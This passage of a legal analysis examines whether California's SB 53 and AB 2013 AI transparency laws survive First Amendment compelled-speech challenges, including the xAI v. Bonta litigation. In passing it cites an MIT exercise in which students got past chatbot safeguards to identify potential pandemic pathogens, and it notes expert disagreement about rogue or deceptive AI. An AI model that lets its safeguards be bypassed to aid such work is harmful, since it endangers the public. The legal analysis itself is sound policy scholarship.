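The release date is plainly factual. The thresholds are too, though less obviously. Google, for example, defined a "critical capability level" for cyberattacks as the point at which a model could significantly assist high-impact attacks, cutting their cost by a factor of ten or more. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, the company reported that the model had passed an earlier alert threshold. Experts may think Google set the critical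 level in the wrong place, but where Google set it is a checkable fact about the company, like the length of its warranty.

That reply needs a limit, because "this is how we define hate speech" is also a fact about a company, and the court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* still ruled against the social media law. A threshold under SB 53 is different because the developer must comply with its own framework. A model that crosses the threshold triggers whatever tests or safeguards the developer has promised, so readers learn what the company will do as well as what it thinks.

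The summarized results are the hardest item to defend. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 60 percent of the questions on a virology test correctly, and concludes that releasing it would not materially raise the risk of a biological attack. The score is a fact, but the conclusion is a prediction about what hostile people could do with the model, and reasonable experts might reject it. The committee wrote that the extent of the risk from rogue or deceptive AI was a matter of "considerable disagreement among experts", and a challenger would surely quote that line.

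The glyphosate decision is still an imperfect precedent for striking the summaries down. California wanted glyphosate sellers to pass on a conclusion they thought false, whereas a developer under SB 53 publishes its own conclusion, even if it finds little danger. But the companies in *NetChoice v. Bonta* would also have written their own risk reports, and they won, so letting developers choose their own words reduces the compelled-speech problem without removing it.

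### "Catastrophic risk" as the state's frame

An objector can also attack the category of "catastrophic risk" itself. SB 53 makes a developer discuss its products in those terms whatever it concludes about them, and some people in the industry think the terms are slanted. In July 2025 Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called the bill's definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching" and many of the misuse scenarios "speculative or unrealistic". Lawmakers later narrowed the definition but kept the term.

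Two decisions from other circuits support this argument. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down a requirement that some companies describe their products as not found to be "DRC conflict free", a label about minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit blocked a Texas law that made booksellers rate the sexual content of books they sold to schools. It held that applying the state's categories required judgment and was more than a disclosure of facts.

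Both laws, however, made companies attach a state-written label to their own goods, and Texas could overrule a bookseller's rating. SB 53 doesn't prescribe a label or the wording of a warning. A developer may write that it considers AI catastrophe far-fetched, as long as it still describes its procedures. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology similarly argues in defense of AB 2013 that a company writing its own disclosure can add context wherever it fears that a bare fact would mislead. The group cites a 2003 Ninth Circuit decision upholding a federal rule on public education about hazardous waste, partly because the rule required no "compelled recitation of a message".

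SB 53 also differs from the laws Calvert (2026) attacks in *The Right Not to Speak* because it does not prescribe wording. California and other states now require social media platforms to carry warnings about the supposed dangers of using them, and Calvert objects that this forces the platforms to express subjective, state-sponsored viewpoints. A similar objection to SB 53 has to rest on the topics the law requires developers to address.

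That complaint would be strongest from a developer that sincerely believes no model can pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it approaches the thresholds it uses, which seems to assume that it uses some. If the Attorney General accepted a framework explaining why the developer had none, the developer would have little to object to. If he insisted on thresholds, it would have to publish a document based on a premise it rejects.

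### The reasoning that lawmakers took out

An earlier version of the bill would have been much easier to attack. The 8 July 2025 text would have required a developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for the release, how it made the decision and the limitations of the assessments it relied on. Amendments agreed later that month appear to have extended this duty to every covered release. They also required developers to explain why their evidence led to the stated results.

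Under the July text, a developer would have had to argue in public that releasing a dangerous model was justified. Because the Ninth Circuit distinguished in *X Corp.* between a company's policies and its reasons for them, a panel of that court would probably have found that this disclosure was not factual and uncontroversial. Other courts might have disagreed, since the Fifth Circuit held in 2023 that a company's reasons for buying back its own shares were factual and uncontroversial.

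The enacted law requires summaries of the assessments and their results, but not the reasoning behind a release. Lawmakers also moved risk assessments of models used in-house from public disclosures to confidential filings, one of several changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to opposition concerns. Developers still have a small duty to give reasons, because they must justify material changes to their frameworks, and a challenger could object to that under *X Corp.* In practice the justification might be routine, such as "we added a threshold for cyberattacks because our newest model is better at them".

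### Redactions, existing practice and the claim of burden

The unlicensed pregnancy centers' case showed that a requirement to disclose even a plain fact can fail *Zauderer* if it is unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court was concerned less with expense than with whether a required message drowns out or deters what the speaker wants to say. SB 53 does little of either, because a developer posts the documents on its own website, in its own words, and can put the risk summaries in a system card it was going to publish anyway.

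Developers' existing practices make it harder to claim that SB 53 imposes a heavy burden. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted approaches similar to its own. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), an archive copy of the act, includes a finding that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice".

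But a challenger could use that finding to ask why the state needs to compel what companies already do. Lawmakers answered that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition might push companies to disclose less. Compelled publication also differs from voluntary publication because SB 53 takes away a company's freedom to stop publishing or leave out an embarrassing result.

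Developers' right to redact answers the complaint that publication would expose trade secrets or help attackers. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies replied that it would be better not to require such information at all than to make developers justify withholding it. Requiring a justification does compel a little more speech. Redaction also creates a problem for California, because the more a developer redacts, the less the public learns and the harder it is to show that the law achieves its purpose.

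### The state's interest and its evidence

If *Zauderer* does not apply, California has to meet a stricter test (premise 4). It can claim an interest in informing the people and businesses that choose between AI models, and in preventing mass-casualty incidents. A court applying *Central Hudson* would probably accept both interests as substantial. It would then ask for evidence that the harm is more than hypothetical, as the Supreme Court did in *NIFLA*.

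The Legislature weakened its own position on this question when it revised the bill's findings. The July draft found "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but the corresponding finding in the enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, refers only to "concern".

The legislative record is stronger than that wording. The committee described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, bypassing the chatbots' safeguards. It also quoted OpenAI's April 2025 system card, in which the company reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A developer that has published such a warning would have trouble persuading a judge that the danger is imaginary. California could add newer evidence in court.

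It is harder to show that publication reduces the danger. The committee argued that outside experts could test models against the published thresholds and check developers' claims. Governor Newsom's expert group expected companies to compete on safety once others could compare their practices, and cited tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about lung cancer. These are sensible predictions rather than measured effects. Courts sometimes accept history and common sense as support for a commercial-speech rule, so the lack of measured effects would not necessarily defeat the law under *Central Hudson*.

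### Confidential reporting as an alternative

SB 53 already contains a challenger's best alternative to public disclosure, the confidential filings on in-house models. The committee thought the most serious risks might appear well before a model's release, which means lawmakers accepted confidential reports for what could be the gravest cases. A challenger would ask why the same arrangement isn't good enough for models on sale.

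Confidential reports to the state would not inform customers, but they might still serve safety in part. Although independent researchers could not check them, the state could hire experts to do so. It could also publish anonymized summaries, as it will for safety incidents. Developers would then not have to address the public themselves, though readers could not tell which model posed which risk.

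Other alternatives look weaker. In *NIFLA* and the glyphosate case, the courts said California could spread its message itself, but there the state already had the information. California cannot publicize a developer's thresholds until the developer reveals them. Relying on voluntary disclosure and punishing only false statements would let a company avoid scrutiny by staying silent. Lawmakers could also drop the publication duties and directly require particular tests and safeguards, as SB 1047 would have done. The industry fought that bill, and this approach would burden less speech but regulate the business much more heavily.

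How much these alternatives matter depends on which test a court applies. *Central Hudson* requires a reasonable fit between the rule and the state's aim, and the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the rule need not be the least restrictive one available. California could defend the transparency report on that basis, because customers can use it when they choose a model. It would find it harder to defend the parts of the framework about models nobody can buy, because confidential reporting would serve much of the same purpose.

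Neither of California's two interests would easily satisfy strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is surely compelling, but confidential reports could serve much of that interest. Informing customers requires publication, but a court probably wouldn't find that interest compelling. A challenger would add that SB 53 exempts smaller developers from the framework and the risk summaries, even though the business groups cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build risky models. California could respond by proving that public scrutiny catches dangers that developers and a state office would miss, but the legislative record supports that mostly by analogy with tobacco and energy companies. Premise 4 is therefore probably true if strict scrutiny applies, and probably false for most of SB 53 if *Central Hudson* does.

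## The test case: xAI's suit over training-data disclosure

In *xAI v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit is considering which First Amendment test applies to an AI transparency law other than SB 53. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, is challenging California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their models.

### What AB 2013 requires

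California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who develops a generative AI system for public use in California, even a free one, must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it, covering twelve topics. Most topics require only plain facts, such as where the datasets came from, how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Two require some explanation, one of how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose and the other of why the developer cleaned or modified them.

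AB 2013 applies to many more companies than SB 53 does. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), the law has no size threshold and covers releases back to January 2022. It exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity or solely to operate aircraft, and defense or national security systems available only to federal bodies. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

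The statute does not say how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that the Attorney General had issued no guidance by January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, and Sokhansanj found both general, especially OpenAI's. If the state accepts summaries like those, xAI will struggle to show that the law makes it reveal anything valuable.

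### xAI's argument

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that California is making it speak about how it builds Grok, and that the law must therefore survive strict scrutiny. In its view, AB 2013 discriminates by content and viewpoint, and the summaries are not commercial speech.

xAI's charge of content discrimination rests on AB 2013's exemptions. A company whose model only helps fly aircraft does not have to disclose its training data, but the maker of a general chatbot does. Sokhansanj considers the argument weak because the exemptions depend on a system's purpose and have no obvious connection to anyone's message. xAI also alleges viewpoint discrimination, claiming that California wants to expose data it regards as biased and so influence what models say. A law with that aim would be very hard to defend, but AB 2013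 does not ask developers to report on bias or on their efforts to reduce it.

In its opening appeal brief of May 2026, xAI relied on the Supreme Court's narrow core definition of commercial speech and added that it had no economic motive to publish the summaries. It had made a broader argument in March, in a brief supporting the drug industry's challenge to Oregon's price-reporting law, that *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* both concern companies that have already chosen to speak. On xAI's reading, a state may restrict an advertisement or make the advertiser add a fact to it, but a company that has stayed silent has produced no commercial speech for the state to regulate.

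If that theory is right, premise 3 hardly matters, because a state would need a compelling reason to make a silent company publish even undisputed facts. The theory would also put many ordinary disclosure laws in doubt.

xAI also claims that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague, but Transformer reports that a win on either ground would probably threaten other AI transparency laws less.

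xAI filed its other suit, against Colorado's AI Act, on 9 April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Colorado has repealed the act, so that case is unlikely to produce a ruling that matters for SB 53.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for central California denied xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, reprints much of his reasoning in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*.

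He first considered whether the summaries were commercial speech, and thought they were under the Ninth Circuit's wider test because they informed people choosing between AI models. A customer deciding whether to rely on a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether its developer had used certain medical data to train it.

Bernal found no sign of the political purpose that xAI alleged. The phrase xAI had quoted, "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Bernal accepted that some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they thought were politically slanted, but he considered them entitled to do so.

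Bernal also distinguished *X Corp. v. Bonta*, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out. The social media law in that case made companies reveal their opinions on hate speech and other controversial subjects, whereas Bernal saw "nothing political" in a customer's questions about medical or scientific training data. The hypothetical about managers' politics in *X Corp.* still poses some difficulty for his reasoning. The best answer is probably that training data, unlike managers' politics, affects how the product performs.

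After finding the speech commercial, Bernal had to choose between *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries factual, noncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as *Zauderer* requires. But the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising. In *Milavetz v. United States* (2010), it noted that it had applied *Central Hudson* to advertising that was not inherently misleading. AB 2013 was even further from the facts of *Zauderer*, so Bernal chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test. The Ninth Circuit's broad reading of *Zauderer* in 2019 gives California good grounds to challenge that choice.

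Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about datasets to evaluate a model. He was less sure that high-level summaries would help with important decisions, or that the law required no more disclosure than necessary. Courts do not usually accept "consumer curiosity" alone as a substantial interest, and he expected the litigation to show whether California had an interest beyond that. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not the likelihood that a preliminary injunction requires.

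That conclusion is vulnerable because Bernal held the gaps in the evidence against xAI, even though he wrote that *Central Hudson* requires the state to justify its law. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that the burden of proof at the injunction stage follows the burden at trial, which gives xAI a reasonable argument that sparse evidence should have counted against California. However, Bernal also criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

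### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Bernal paused the trial-court case while the appeal was pending, and AB 2013 remained in force.

California responded in July that the summaries are factual product disclosures that deserve lenient review, and that they help people compare systems and judge their possible limitations. It also said that xAI had not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

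Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed a supporting brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, asking the court to apply *Zauderer* and say so clearly. The coalition compares the summaries to ingredient labels, and notes that xAI's lawyer accepted the comparison when arguing about trade secrets in February. Its best argument, which answers Bernal's worry about mere curiosity, is that businesses that buy AI systems have practical reasons to ask what data a model was trained on, because they can face liability for copyright infringement or breaches of privacy law. The coalition also responds to the charge of viewpoint discrimination by pointing out that "bias" in a dataset is often a technical flaw. For instance, a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will predict weekend traffic badly.

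The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also sided with California, so free-speech advocates are not united against such laws. In its case summary, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues for relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public. But it also says that transparency helps users decide "as both consumers and citizens", and the reference to citizens fits poorly with a defense based on commercial speech. It would fit even less well in a defense of SB 53, because many readers of a safety framework will never buy anything from the developer.

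AI researchers and two AI policy groups supported the law on technical grounds, arguing that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). One of their examples was benchmark contamination, which happens when a model sees a test's questions during training. This problem also affects SB 53, because contaminated safety tests can make the results in a transparency report misleading.

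xAI has an ally in Morgan, of the Washington Legal Foundation, who praised its brief in the Oregon case. He agrees with xAI that if Oregon's law stands, a government can demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting.

Judge Danielle Forrest raised a similar concern when the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI recounts that she asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. One possible limit is that the state may demand only information that describes the product and has little meaning apart from it. AB 2013 would easily meet that test, but SB 53's required passages on models kept in-house would not. California could therefore win this case with an argument that makes SB 53 harder to defend. The court had not published a decision as of 28 November.

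### xAI's own framework

On 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, xAI published the *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. The title closely matches SB 53's name for the safety document the law requires, and the framework also contains xAI's disclosure under AB 2013. That disclosure lists broad categories of data, including public internet data and third-party material.

The coalition cites this disclosure as evidence that the burden is light, and says xAI has not "shuttered its doors". That is a fair reply to xAI's claim that the law is economically devastating, but it does not answer the First Amendment claim, because a company that obeys a law while challenging it has not agreed to speak. It also does not show that xAI's disclosure is detailed enough to satisfy the statute. Still, xAI would have trouble arguing that it could not write the kind of document SB 53 requires.

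### What each ruling would mean for SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A ruling under *Zauderer* would help SB 53 the most. AB 2013 would very likely survive, and states could require companies to disclose basic facts about AI products without showing that anyone had misled customers. SB 53's risk summaries would be less secure, because a ruling about datasets need not decide whether a developer's conclusions about danger are factual and uncontroversial. But if the judges relied on xAI's freedom to write its own summary, as the coalition urges, California could make almost the same argument for SB 53.

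If the panel applies *Central Hudson*, as Bernal did, a case about SB 53 would depend on evidence that publication makes people safer or helps customers choose. California would have a reasonable chance of winning, but only after a longer and more expensive fight. Transformer reports that even this test would give companies stronger grounds to sue and perhaps to delay laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, worries that disclosure duties could pause and resume unpredictably while developers' models become more capable.

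The damage to SB 53 would depend on why a court applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013. The worst outcome would be a holding that AB 2013's summaries are not commercial speech because they do not propose a transaction. SB 53's safety frameworks do not propose one either, so a court would probably strike down the duties to publish frameworks and risk summaries. A holding based on AB 2013's exemptions would do less harm, because lawmakers could remove them. But it could still threaten SB 53, whose main duties apply only to the largest developers, because xAI argues in its brief in the Oregon case that discrimination between speakers is itself a constitutional defect.

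A broad ruling applying strict scrutiny seems unlikely at this stage. A Ninth Circuit panel must follow the court's earlier published decisions, including *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, unless it can distinguish them. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that joined the coalition's brief, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low".

The panel could also avoid the larger question. It might hold only that xAI's evidence was too weak to justify an injunction, or send the case back because Bernal put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Either ruling would leave SB 53's legal position roughly unchanged. If the decision were an unpublished memorandum, trial courts in California would not have to follow it.

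None of these outcomes would bind a court hearing a challenge to New York's RAISE Act. That court would start from the Second Circuit's broad reading of *Zauderer*. A win for xAI would still give a challenger in New York a detailed opinion to cite, and the resulting conflict between appeals courts would make Supreme Court review more likely.

The Supreme Court could settle the question for both states sooner if it agrees to hear the drug industry's challenge to the Oregon law. In June the justices asked for the government's views in that case, and Morgan cites an estimate that they eventually take 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which they do so. xAI contends that Bernal felt bound by *Stolfi* when he classified the summaries as commercial speech, so a reversal would weaken his ruling even if the Ninth Circuit had affirmed it. The coalition replies that two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2019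 support the ruling without *Stolfi*.

### Why SB 53 could do worse or better than AB 2013

SB 53 is more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge than AB 2013 because it requires developers to make judgments about danger. A developer can describe its datasets without saying whether its model is safe, just as a food company can list sugar without discussing diabetes. Under SB 53, it has to assess how the model might contribute to mass deaths and summarize its findings. Bernal's reasoning would not easily extend to that requirement. He emphasized that AB 2013 gave customers information for judging a product's quality, which does little to justify making a developer publish its plans for models it never sells.

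But SB 53's purpose, preventing mass-casualty incidents, is weightier than AB 2013's. California defends AB 2013 mainly by arguing that the summaries help consumers, and Bernal doubted how much they would help. xAI also accepted, in a footnote to its Supreme Court brief, that health and safety warnings may qualify for *Zauderer* because of their long history. SB 53's documents are closer to that tradition than a list of data sources is, though they are not warnings in the usual sense, since a developer may report that it found little danger.

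In its brief, xAI calls its training data the "secret sauce" behind its models and says that silence protects it from competitors. AB 2013 contains no express right to withhold such secrets, but SB 53 lets developers redact them. A challenger to SB 53 would therefore have to rely less on the loss of secrets and more on its objection to discussing catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 also limits the state's demands more clearly. AB 2013's list of twelve topics is open-ended, whereas SB 53 ties its risk disclosures to a defined set of catastrophes, so California would have a more precise answer to Judge Forrest's question.
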